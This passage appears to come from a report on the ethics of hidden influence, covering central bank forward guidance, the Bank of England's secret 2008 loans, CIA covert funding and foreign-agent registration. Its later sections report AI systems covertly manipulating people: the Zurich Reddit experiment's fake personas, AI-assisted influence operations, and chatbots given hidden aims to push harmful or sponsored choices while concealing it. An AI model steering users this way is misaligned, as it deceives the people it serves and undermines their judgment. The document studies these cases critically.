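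Kuziemko and Werker could find the pattern because the United States had published decades of aid figures and the seats rotated on a fixed schedule. Anyone looking for a similar pattern in an AI advisor's recommendations would need a comparable record of its advice.

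## Central bank forward guidance: influence that depends on being announced

Forward guidance is a central bank's public statements about the likely or promised path of its future policy. The bank wants investors, companies and households to change their plans in response, so they have to hear the statements. American influence over members of the Security Council, by contrast, was so hard to see that researchers needed decades of aid records to infer it.

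### How words about next year change rates today

A central bank sets a very short-term interest rate, usually for overnight loans. But a company that builds a warehouse borrows for years, and the rate it pays depends largely on what lenders expect short-term rates to be over that time.

Suppose the short-term rate is 4% and everyone expects it to stay there. A two-year loan will cost about 4% a year, ignoring the extra that lenders charge for tying up their money. If the central bank convinces lenders that it will cut the rate to 2% next year, the two-year rate falls to about 3%, because lending for one year at a time would earn 4% and then 2%. The warehouse becomes cheaper to finance before the central bank has cut anything.

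This matters most when the short-term rate is already near zero, as it was in the United States for seven years after the 2008 financial crisis. A central bank with no room left to cut can still lower long-term rates by changing what people expect.

### Forecasts and promises

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, distinguish forecasts from commitments. (The FOMC, or Federal Open Market Committee, sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve.) In Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, a central bank forecasts the economy and its own policy but promises nothing. In Odyssean guidance, it publicly commits to depart later from its usual policy. The name refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

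A central bank needs to be bound to its promises because it may later prefer to break them. Suppose that during a slump it promises to keep its rate at zero for a year longer than its usual policy would justify. People then expect a stronger recovery and somewhat higher inflation. Long-term rates fall, and borrowers also expect to repay in money that is worth less, so they spend more now. By the time the recovery arrives, that spending has already happened. Keeping the promise would then only bring more inflation than the bank likes, so it would rather raise rates. Campbell and colleagues write that the temptation arises "precisely because the policy rule describes its preferred behavior". Investors can foresee this, so they may not believe the promise.

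People can also easily mistake a forecast for a promise. If a central bank announces that rates will stay near zero for two more years, a builder who takes this as a promise expects cheap credit and a better economy, while one who takes it as a forecast may conclude that the bank expects two bad years and postpone building a warehouse.

Something like this seems to have happened in the United States, where private forecasters revised their predictions for the economy in ways that puzzled economists after the Fed's announcements changed the rates investors expected. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, attribute these revisions entirely to Delphic guidance. The forecasters were apparently learning what the Fed knew about the economy. Much of the movement in expected rates on announcement days remained unexplained,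 so the Fed may have communicated some commitments too.

In 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said repeatedly that it didn't expect to raise its interest rate from 0.1% until 2024 at the earliest. It attached conditions about inflation, but many borrowers took this as a promise. The bank began raising rates in May 2022, and its governor, Philip Lowe, later apologised to people who had acted on the bank's guidance.

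### Sincerity, completeness and mandate

Forward guidance is steering, since the central bank favours an outcome and tries to move other people's decisions toward it. But those people know that the bank is doing this, and why. Forward guidance also fits Kant's positive principle unusually well, because it can succeed only when made public. The remaining ethical questions are whether the bank means what it says, whether it leaves out anything important, and whether it should be pursuing that outcome.

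A central bank deceives people if it publishes a gloomier forecast than it believes in order to push long-term rates down, or makes a promise it already plans to break. Giving an honest forecast and later changing its mind is not deception. Outsiders would struggle to tell the difference because they can't see what the bank believes or plans. The Fed publishes full transcripts of its meetings after about five years, which at least lets historians compare what officials announced with what they told one another.

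The difficulty in Australia was getting the whole message across. The bank published its conditions, but the date was much easier to remember. An AI advisor could mislead the aide in the same way if it openly recommends the pandemic bill but mentions only in a footnote that its advice assumes a friendlier Senate.

Congress has given the Fed a mandate to pursue stable prices and maximum employment. Guidance designed to help a president win re-election would be wrong even if the Fed announced the purpose, because it falls outside that mandate. Likewise, an AI vendor doesn't gain the right to pursue an aim by disclosing it.

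### When the Fed defended secrecy

In 1975 a law student, David Merrill, sued for immediate access to the policy instructions that the FOMC issued after its meetings. The committee waited weeks to publish them, and its lawyers argued, among other things, that early release would make interest rates more variable. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the Fed could delay publication if immediate release would significantly harm monetary policy or the government's commercial interests, and a lower court later accepted that it would cause such harm.

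Marvin Goodfriend, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, checked this defence against economic theory in *Monetary Mystique* (1986) and found potential benefits as well as costs in central bank secrecy. Svensson (2022), in *Monetary Mystique and the Fed's Path Toward Increased Transparency*, goes further and writes that Goodfriend "completely demolished" the committee's arguments. Svensson may be generous because he was writing in a book in Goodfriend's honour, but the argument about variable rates does look weak. Smooth interest rates are a doubtful benefit if they are smooth only because investors are slow to learn what the Fed is doing.

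The Fed still took years to change. Until 1994, investors had to work out its decisions mainly from its trades in the money market. According to the Associated Press report *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates* (ABC News, 2026), the Fed issued its first post-meeting statement on 4 February 1994, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day. The fall is poor evidence that secrecy is better, because the Fed was also raising its rate for the first time in five years. The Fed later added regular hints about future policy, then began publishing projections and holding press conferences.

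### Less guidance in 2026

Several leading central banks now want to give less guidance. In June 2026, at his first meeting as Fed chair, Kevin Warsh announced that the committee had dropped forward guidance. The post-meeting statement shrank from 341 words in April to 132.

Warsh also declined to contribute to the "dot plot", a chart of each policymaker's anonymous projection for interest rates. Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks such projections hold the Fed to a predetermined course. The other 18 policymakers submitted theirs, and nine projected a rate increase by the end of the year. A reporter told Warsh that investors had taken this as guidance anyway.

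Warsh's more interesting argument, in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), is that guidance can limit what the Fed learns from markets. Central bankers rely on market prices for information about the economy. If investors are merely "reflecting back what we've said", the Fed mistakes its own views for new information.

Critics worry more about the harm silence could do. George Pearkes, a market strategist, told the Associated Press that guidance had calmed markets and lowered borrowing rates, and that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without it. In the opinion piece *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, Mahedy (2026), an economist who has seen the Fed's process from inside, accepts that the old guidance had begun to lock policy in. But he says most of the committee regards transparency as the bedrock of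 monetary policy, and he thinks Warsh handled his colleagues badly.

European central bankers share some of Warsh's doubts. At a conference in Sintra, Portugal, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England said that guidance is much easier to introduce than to remove (Canepa and Koranyi, 2026, *In Sintra, world’s central bankers find ally in new Fed chief*). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank no longer needed complex forms of guidance and proposed "framework guidance" instead. According to The Corner's *ECB and Fed adopt ‘dovish’ stance in Sintra*, this means telling investors how the ECB makes decisions and which indicators and risks matter most to it, so that they can adjust their expectations as the data change. Warsh showed little interest in explaining the Fed's approach this way.

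The Fed still influences expectations. Before its September meeting, investors came to expect higher rates, and the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) attribute this partly to the committee's communications. The Fed raised its rate that month. In October it held the rate steady, and Warsh spoke of its "readiness to act as circumstances require", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Investors will infer a hint from such a statement even if he doesn't intend one.

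An AI advisor told to stop making recommendations would face a similar problem, because aides would still infer recommendations from the order in which it listed bills. Framework guidance is a better model than silence. The advisor can explain which facts would move a bill up or down the list and leave the aide to check them.

### Why people give a shared signal too much weight

Warsh's worry about investors who echo the Fed resembles a general result about public information that Morris and Shin proved in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, each person wants to act on an accurate view of the economy but also to do what others do. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has some private information.

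The public signal is useful in two ways. It contains information about the economy, and because everyone else has seen it too, it helps each person predict what the others will do. People therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. That weight is

α / (α + β(1 − r)),

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of each person's private information, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching one another. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. If public and private information are equally precise, the best estimate of the truth gives each a weight of 50%. But people give the public signal 67% when r is 0.5, and 80% when r is 0.75.

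Errors in private information tend to cancel out across a crowd, while an error in the public signal pushes everyone the same way. Morris and Shin also assume that society gains only from accuracy, because one person's gain from matching the crowd is another's loss. A more accurate public signal always helps if people have no useful private information, but it can hurt if they have some.

For example, suppose r is 0.75 and private information is 16 times as precise as the public signal. People should give the public signal about 6% of the weight, but they give it 20%. With the public signal's precision set at 1, the average squared error is 0.08, compared with 0.0625 if nothing had been published.

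Svensson replied in 2006 with a comment whose title calls the 2002 article "Actually Pro-Transparency, Not Con". He showed that making the public signal slightly more precise does harm in this model only if the signal is less than one-eighth as precise as private information. If the signal is at least as precise as private information, publishing it is always better than withholding it. Svensson thought the harmful case was unlikely because central banks employ hundreds of economists.

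Experimental results are consistent with this. Participants give public signals less weight than the theory predicts, according to *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*. However, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) point out in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* that the wish to match others also makes people pay more attention to public disclosures in the first place. Yet they too start from the observation that forward guidance affects the real economy less than it does in models.

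### Many institutions, one AI model

An AI model that many institutions consult is something like a public signal, though each official reads its answers in private. Officials often have reasons to make the same decisions as their counterparts. A regulator whose rules differ from its neighbours' may lose companies to them, and an official who makes the same mistake as everyone else is unlikely to lose his job over it. Officials who know that their counterparts use the same model may therefore rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

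Svensson's reply is partly reassuring here. A current model probably knows far more than most officials about general questions, such as what the research says about insulin prices. But local staff's knowledge of whether patients could reach another hospital if a rural one closed could easily be more than eight times as precise as the model's. The danger is greatest when officials set aside what they know because everyone else seems to be following the model.

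The errors in Morris and Shin's public signal are all unintentional. Suppose a developer secretly tilts the model toward stricter rules. If the model and the officials' own information are equally precise, and r is 0.75, the average decision moves by 80% of the tilt, compared with 50% if officials didn't care about matching each other (r = 0). If the developer disclosed the exact size of the tilt, officials could subtract it and the steering would have no effect. Real disclosures are rarely that exact, and the experiments on nudges suggest that people often don't know how to correct for an influence.

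A ministry could also run into Warsh's problem if it consulted twenty agencies that all relied on one model. Lagarde has suggested that central banks could use AI tools to test their decisions under different scenarios. If investors used the same model as a central bank, market prices would be a poor check on the model's mistakes.

### The Bank of England's secret loans

Central bankers have a stronger case for secrecy when an announcement could cause a panic. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the next day its customers queued to withdraw their savings. A year later, when two much larger banks were running out of cash, the Bank of England lent to them without telling the public.

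The Bank of England began lending to HBOS on 1 October 2008 and to Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) on 7 October (Decker and French, 2025). The two banks secured the borrowing with pools of loans that the Bank wouldn't accept in its ordinary operations. According to The Independent's *Revealed*, lending peaked at £36.6 billion for RBS and £25.4 billion for HBOS. Combined lending peaked at £61.6 billion on 17 October. HBOS finished repaying on 16 January 2009, and the lending made the government about £175 million in profit, according to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*.

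The Treasury and the financial regulator knew about the loans, and the Treasury agreed to cover some of the possible losses. The public found out on 24 November 2009, when the Bank disclosed the loans to the House of Commons Treasury committee. The BBC (2009) reported that the Bank had felt safe disclosing them only after the two banks' longer-term rescue deals were complete, a couple of weeks earlier.

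HousingWire quoted the Bank's explanation that it can usually sustain confidence best by delaying disclosure until the disclosure itself would no longer cause a disturbance. Eddie George, then the Bank's governor, had already said in a 1993 lecture that the Bank would usually try to keep such support secret at the time. The loans were therefore a case of second-order publicity, because they were secret but followed an openly stated practice.

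The argument for secrecy is strong because a bank run can be self-fulfilling. A depositor who thinks her bank is sound still has reason to withdraw her money if she expects others to withdraw theirs. Each depositor acts reasonably, yet together they can ruin a bank that would have survived. Depositors might well agree in advance to a rule that keeps emergency loans secret for a while. The run on Northern Rock doesn't prove that RBS and HBOS would have suffered one too, but officials had little reason to take that risk.

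The secrecy is much harder to defend in the case of Lloyds TSB, which was buying HBOS. Lloyds shareholders approved the takeover in November 2008 without knowing about the loans. The government wanted the deal and had set aside competition objections to it, so officials were withholding a relevant fact from shareholders they hoped would approve it. City A.M.'s *Bank gave secret 62bn loan to HBOS and RBS* quotes the Conservative MP Michael Fallon's complaint that the shareholders "were kept in the dark". In 2019 the High Court found that Lloyds' directors should have disclosed the emergency support in some form, but it dismissed the shareholders' claim because they hadn't shown that disclosure would have stopped the takeover.

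A full review came only four years after the lending began. Plenderleith (2012), a former executive director of the Bank, examined the loans in *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*. He did so at the request of the Bank's governing body, to draw lessons for future lending to individual institutions.

### What made the delay defensible

Several features of the case supported the delay:

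- the Bank had described its general practice in public beforehand;
- news of the loans could have caused the very collapse they were meant to prevent, even if lending was the right decision;
- ministers responsible for the public money knew about the loans and could object;
- the danger was temporary, and the Bank disclosed the loans itself once it judged that the danger had passed;
- the Bank kept records that others could examine later.

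The Lloyds vote suggests a further condition, that nobody should have to make a hard-to-reverse decision while officials hide a relevant fact. If officials couldn't safely tell the shareholders, they could have tried to postpone the vote, though a delay might have alarmed investors too. They had less excuse for not telling Parliament, because they could have briefed a committee chair in confidence. The ten-month wait between the last repayment and the disclosure is also questionable, although both banks still depended on public support.

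The Bank kept its loans secret from depositors and investors, but the ministers accountable for the risk knew about them. An AI advisor that steers a minister without telling her hides its influence from the person accountable for the decision.

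## Covert influence operations: true content from a hidden source

A covert influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. The messages may be true, and the people who deliver them may believe them. The vendor who secretly tells an AI advisor to promote the pandemic bill works this way, even if the advisor gives the aide a good argument. The Bank of England's secrecy was different because it hid its emergency loans, but everyone knew who was speaking when it made a statement.

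### Covert action in US law

According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Congress first defined covert action in law in 1991. It was responding to the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels. The law covers activities meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". This definition doesn't depend on whether the message is true, so it includes secretly planting an accurate article in a foreign newspaper but not an ambassador's lie at a press conference.

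The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 413b*, requires the president to report covert actions, and any significant change to them, to the congressional intelligence committees. This is another case of second-order publicity, because the rule is public even though the acts are secret. But the committees answer to American voters, and nobody on them represents the foreigners whose opinions the operation is meant to change.

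### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

From 1950 the CIA secretly funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist writers, scholars and artists based in Paris. The Congress hosted dozens of conferences and published journals, including the London monthly *Encounter*. The CIA's *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950* describes the Congress's members as "egotistical, free-thinking, and even anti-American in their politics", so they were unlikely to say things just because they were told to.

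Persuasion's *The Long War of Ideas* recounts that the *New York Times* reported the subsidy in April 1966. In February 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* exposed the CIA's funding of an American student association, and other reporters traced the agency's money to dozens more groups. In March a government committee concluded that the United States should stop covertly funding the country's educational and voluntary organisations.

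The poet Stephen Spender edited *Encounter* from 1953, largely unaware that the CIA paid for almost all of it. When he found out, he wrote that the recipient of such money appears "in the role either of knave or of fool", according to elle laren's *Stephen Spender and the CIA*. He resigned soon afterwards. The critic Dwight Macdonald told the Congress's administrator that he had "been played for a sucker", according to Powerbase's *Political Warfare Timeline 1967*.

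A sponsor can influence a magazine's readers by affecting which essays it publishes, even if the sponsor never edits them. A defender of the operation can rightly say that these writers published what they believed, and that the source of the money doesn't make any single argument against Stalinism better or worse, but this defense doesn't cover the selection of essays. O'Brien, in *Some Encounters with the Culturally Free*, points out that the CIA had no need to pressure an editor if it had picked him in the first place. In 1958 *Encounter* turned down an essay by Macdonald that was scathing about American life. Historians still argue about why, and readers at the time had no reason to ask because they didn't know about the CIA's role.

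Readers also took the magazine as evidence of what independent intellectuals thought. Someone in London who saw left-leaning writers reject communism month after month could reasonably conclude that people with no stake were coming to that view. Many of the writers did fit that description, but the CIA had decided which of them got a well-funded magazine. Readers who knew this would rightly have given the overall impression less weight.

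The writers also complained that the CIA had used their reputations for independence without asking them, and some would have refused. Once the story broke, their opponents could dismiss their sincere views as paid ones, which hurt the cause the money was meant to help.

### Beitz's objections, and the reply that the other side does it too

Beitz (1989), in *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem*, argues that covert operations are often manipulative and sometimes anonymous, and that both are serious faults in a democracy's policy. He cites the political theorist Robert Goodin's definition of manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against "the putative will of its objects", meaning what they would presumably want. The CIA's secret funding of the Congress for Cultural Freedom was clearly deceptive. It probably also went against the will of many readers and writers, since the CIA would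 have had little reason to hide the money if it had expected them not to mind.

Anonymity also makes influence harder to contest. A Sri Lankan who resents her electricity bill can blame the IMF, but people who don't know that a foreign government is influencing them can't protest to it or vote against its allies. Voters in the sponsoring country can't object either. Beitz therefore considers it crucial to ask whether any form of accountability can control the executive's secret use of power. Iran-Contra gave him reason for doubt, because the officials involved had bypassed the oversight that Congress set up in the 1970s.

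Covert operations are usually defended as a response to an adversary's covert operations. A panel appointed by President Eisenhower gave the crudest version of this defence in 1954, writing of the contest with communism, "There are no rules in such a game." Perry gives a more careful version in *Repugnant Philosophy*. The Soviet Union was secretly funding communist parties in postwar France, Italy and Japan, and CIA money for centrist parties helped to offset this. Perry thinks the consequences would almost certainly have been grave without the CIA money. He still concludes that politicians who take secret payments undermine public trust, because citizens can rightly suspect that the money has clouded the politicians' judgment.

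William Colby ran the Italian programme in the 1950s and later directed the CIA. Colby (1989) argued that covert action could be justified if it was a proportionate act of self-defence. Beitz, in the same journal issue, called Colby's reading of self-defence "extremely elastic". Perry recounts a more damaging exchange. The journalist Oriana Fallaci asked Colby what he would do if she came to the United States and financed a party, 21 politicians and some journalists. He said he would report her to the FBI. Colby could have answered that he was helping democrats and she might not be, but every sponsor believes something similar.

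A rival's secret money may justify helping the other side, but the helper still has to justify keeping its own money secret. In Chile's 1964 presidential election, the CIA spent about $3 million, much of it to support the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei against the socialist Salvador Allende. According to Barry's *Managing Covert Political Action*, US officials apparently justified the secrecy on the grounds that voters would think less of Frei if they knew how much American support he had. Voters were entitled to consider that support when deciding whether to elect him.

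Barry is fairly forgiving of the 1964 operation. He objects mainly to its forgeries, which purported to come from Allende's side, and says that true information about Allende's links to Cuba and the Soviet Union should have been enough. Secretly supplying truthful information is in the lowest category on his scale of ethical concern.

Skerker (2023), in *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations*, is stricter about hidden sources. He argues that deceiving people about who is speaking is normally wrong, even if the message is true and the purpose is just, unless they are "liable" to deception, meaning that deceiving them does them no wrong. Enemy spies, for instance, are liable because they practise deception themselves. His verdicts on four cases show that the truth of the message alone makes little difference.

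| Operation | Message | Stated source | Skerker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster | True | True | Largely unproblematic |
| LC-Cassock (1960s): CIA copies of East German magazines, with accurate news added | True | False | Probably justified |
| Neptun (1964): Czechoslovak agents sank real Nazi documents in a lake for a film crew to find | True | False | Unjust, because the aim was to discredit West Germany |
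| Mincemeat (1943): British agents planted false invasion plans on a corpse for German intelligence | False | False | Justified |

Skerker makes his exception for LC-Cassock because the CIA was undoing another deception. East Germany's own magazines were propaganda, and its citizens could not easily get the same news from an open source. He also worries about what the secret police might have done to readers who acted on it. This reasoning doesn't extend to *Encounter*, whose London readers could buy any newspaper. It also doesn't cover the Senate aide, who can be told both that the pandemic bill matters and who wants her to know that.

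### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, announced that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on it. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts to see whether they would change people's views (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

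Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a second AI searched people's posting histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics to help tailor the replies. Particle.news' *University of Zurich Halts AI Study After Reddit Experiment Sparks Legal Action* reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, about one delta for every 13 comments.

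In a preliminary write-up, the researchers claimed that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. The figure deserves caution because users may publicly award a delta out of courtesy as well as to report a changed mind, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The researchers later decided not to publish, so the claim never went through peer review.

The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible", and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments (quoted in Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). They also said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it wasn't harmful.

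The first point is partly right, because people may well respond differently to a commenter they know is an AI. But OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without involving anyone who hadn't consented. The researchers could also have asked the moderators to approve a secret experiment in general terms, leaving members unsure which comments belonged to it. The moderators might well have refused. One of them told Retraction Watch that the team hadn't asked first and had actively manipulated members, which was "a line we cannot accept being crossed". The secrecy therefore avoided a possible legitimate refusal as well as a change in people's behaviour.

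The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university's ethics commission had formally warned the lead researcher, but the university replied that suppressing the work would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee. The committee said it would adopt a stricter review process. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company removed the accounts and made formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

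A comment that says "I am a sexual assault survivor, and I think this" is testimony, and its force depends on there being such a person. Some readers asked why it mattered who wrote the comments, since everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym and an argument should be judged on its merits. That is a reasonable question about a purely logical argument, but these comments also relied on claims of personal experience. *Encounter*'s writers at least held the opinions they published, whereas nobody behind the Zurich accounts had lived through what the comments described.

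### Operations that used AI in 2026

Much of the public evidence about more recent operations comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts that use its models for them. The company counts an operation as covert influence if it hides the identity or the intentions of the people behind it. That definition would cover a vendor that puts its name on an AI advisor but hides its intentions from the senator.

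OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) reports that the operation published an index of countries' "sovereignty" to make the institute look like a serious source.

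A case that OpenAI disclosed in October has more in common with the Congress for Cultural Freedom. Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help set up a "Social Research Center", supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and ran it through an invented person. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local people who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they were working for. Much of what it published seems to have been their own work rather than AI text. The wider campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, partly with fake leaked documents.

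OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers an Iranian campaign that placed articles in news outlets under the names of invented journalists. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, the first it had classed as high-impact.

Officials have been direct targets too. In February, Carrier Management (2026) reported that accounts probably based in China had used OpenAI's models to write emails to state-level US officials and to policy analysts in business and finance, offering to pay them for consultations. The purpose may have been to gather information rather than to change policy, but an official who accepted would have been taking money from a client they couldn't identify.

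True or plausible content makes these cases harder to handle. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, again probably Chinese, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher household electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely say the same thing. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in associating their critics with Beijing. Exposing the accounts gives readers a reason not to count those comments as public opinion, but it isn't evidence about whether data centres raise bills, and that claim still needs an answer.

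CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites, covering 14 US states, that researchers believe was built to make chatbots favour certain candidates. An AI advisor that searches the web could repeat this material to an aide in its own neutral voice, and neither the vendor nor the aide would know that an outsider was steering the aide's memo.

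None of this shows that the operations changed many minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, thinks AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but finds their effect on public opinion still uncertain. OpenAI can report only the operations that use its models and that it catches.

### Why foreign agents have to register

The United States has required disclosure from foreign governments' paid advocates since the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which Congress passed after finding that Nazi Germany was paying American publicists. Unless an exemption applies, people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, party, company or individual must:

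- register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to the work, name the client and file the terms;
- report their activities, income and spending every six months;
- label the material they distribute for the client, and file copies of it;
- tell any official they lobby for the client that they are its registered agent, and give their latest registration statement to any congressional committee before which they testify for it.

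The act applies whether or not the material is true. In a 1943 dissent, Justice Hugo Black explained that the law rests on trusting people to tell truth from falsehood, provided they aren't misled into thinking the information comes from a disinterested source. This approach is practical because readers can often check a claim about acid rain themselves, but they can't tell from the text who paid for it. And a government that ruled on the truth of political material would be a censor, whereas it can usually establish who paid for the material from bank records.

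A label can still unfairly discredit a true message. In the 1980s Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, which the Foreign Agents Registration Act then classed as "political propaganda". He argued that the term would damage his reputation. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1987, partly because the statute's definition covered accurate as well as false material and the law didn't stop anyone from showing the films. Three justices dissented because they thought the official label would lead audiences to dismiss the films. In 1995 Congress replaced the term with "informational materials" but kept the disclosure requirement.

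The act covers only foreign clients, which leaves a large gap. If an American vaccine maker pays an AI vendor to promote the pandemic bill, the act doesn't apply, although the senator has just as much reason to want to know. A duty to name the client also works only for people who know who the client is. The researchers at the Social Research Center couldn't have named theirs, and neither could an aide who passes on a memo from a secretly instructed AI advisor.

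## Whether hidden AI steering works and whether disclosure protects people

Registration laws for foreign agents rest on the idea that people judge a message better once they know who paid for it. Economic theory supports this, as long as people learn how the advice is slanted and know how to correct for it. In experiments, people often fail to correct for the slant, and a short label on a chatbot's recommendation does little to protect them.

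### One hundred projects and a biased advisor

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask how far a prosecutor can sway a judge who knows the prosecutor wants a conviction. Their numbers also fit a board that uses an AI advisor. Suppose each project has a 30% chance of being good, and the board approves any project it is at least 50% sure is good. The advisor can tell which projects are good, but its vendor profits from every approval.

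Out of 100 typical projects, 30 are good. Without advice, the board rejects all 100, because a 30% chance that a project is good is below its threshold. An honest advisor recommends the 30 good projects and the board approves them, so the approval rate is 30%.

Now suppose the vendor discloses that its advisor recommends all 30 good projects and 30 of the 70 bad ones. The board is then exactly 50% sure that a recommended project is good, which is just enough for it to approve, so it approves all 60. No disclosed policy can get more projects approved, since at least half of those the board approves must be good and there are only 30 good ones.

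This limit depends on the board knowing the policy. If the vendor hides it and the board assumes the advisor is honest, the board takes every recommendation as proof that the project is good. The advisor can then recommend all 100 projects, and the board approves them all.

| Advisor | Projects approved | Bad projects approved | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
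| Honest | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Biased, policy disclosed | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Biased, policy hidden | 100 | 70 | 30 |

With the disclosed bias, the board does as well as it would with no advisor. A rational board that knows the advisor's policy can always ignore the advice, so the advice can't harm it on average, but hiding the policy makes such harm possible.

Mild suspicion doesn't restore it. Suppose the board thinks there is a probability s that the advisor recommends every project, and otherwise believes it is honest. After a recommendation, the board's probability that the project is good is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7s), which stays at 50% or more until s passes 3/7, or about 43%. A notice that "This system may steer you" would therefore not change the board's decision unless it raised s above that level.

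A board that knows the vendor's interest could also set a stricter standard, such as approving only projects it is at least 75% confident are good. The vendor's best disclosed policy would then be to recommend the 30 good projects and only 10 bad ones, and the board would decide correctly 90 times. But the board would have to keep to that standard even when a project looked 60% likely to be good and seemed worth approving.

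Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the advisor can't depart from its policy once it has seen the facts. They compare this to drug trials, whose designs researchers have to register in advance. A vendor that quietly edits its advisor's instructions between board meetings breaks the assumption. The model also leaves out time. A board that approved every project would presumably notice when most of them failed, so a vendor that wanted to keep its steering hidden would have reason to do less of it.

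### How well hidden steering works

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 participants worked through imaginary problems about either purchases or personal conflicts. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. One group had an agent that tried to help them. A second had an agent with a hidden aim that favoured a harmful option, and a third had an agent with a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics to use.

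In decisions about purchases, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the plain manipulative agent, 60% with the one that used tactics, and 28% with the helpful agent. (The article's abstract gives 62% for the plain manipulative agent and 36% for the helpful one.) In decisions about personal conflicts, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%, in the same order.

The tactics therefore gave the agent little or no extra influence over these choices. In purchasing decisions, they may even have made its hidden aim easier to notice, since 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the manipulative agent without the tactics. Most people still called both manipulative agents helpful. A vendor can apparently steer its users just by giving the agent an aim, without any expertise in persuasion. But the problems were hypothetical, so participants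 lost nothing by choosing badly.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger pair of experiments in which participants had something to gain. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026. They randomly designated one in five books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

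| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

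Listing the sponsored books first had little effect compared with describing them persuasively. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary these tactics experimentally, so the link may not be causal. Still, it suggests that an AI advisor could help the pandemic bill more by describing the insulin bill flatly than by listing the pandemic bill first.

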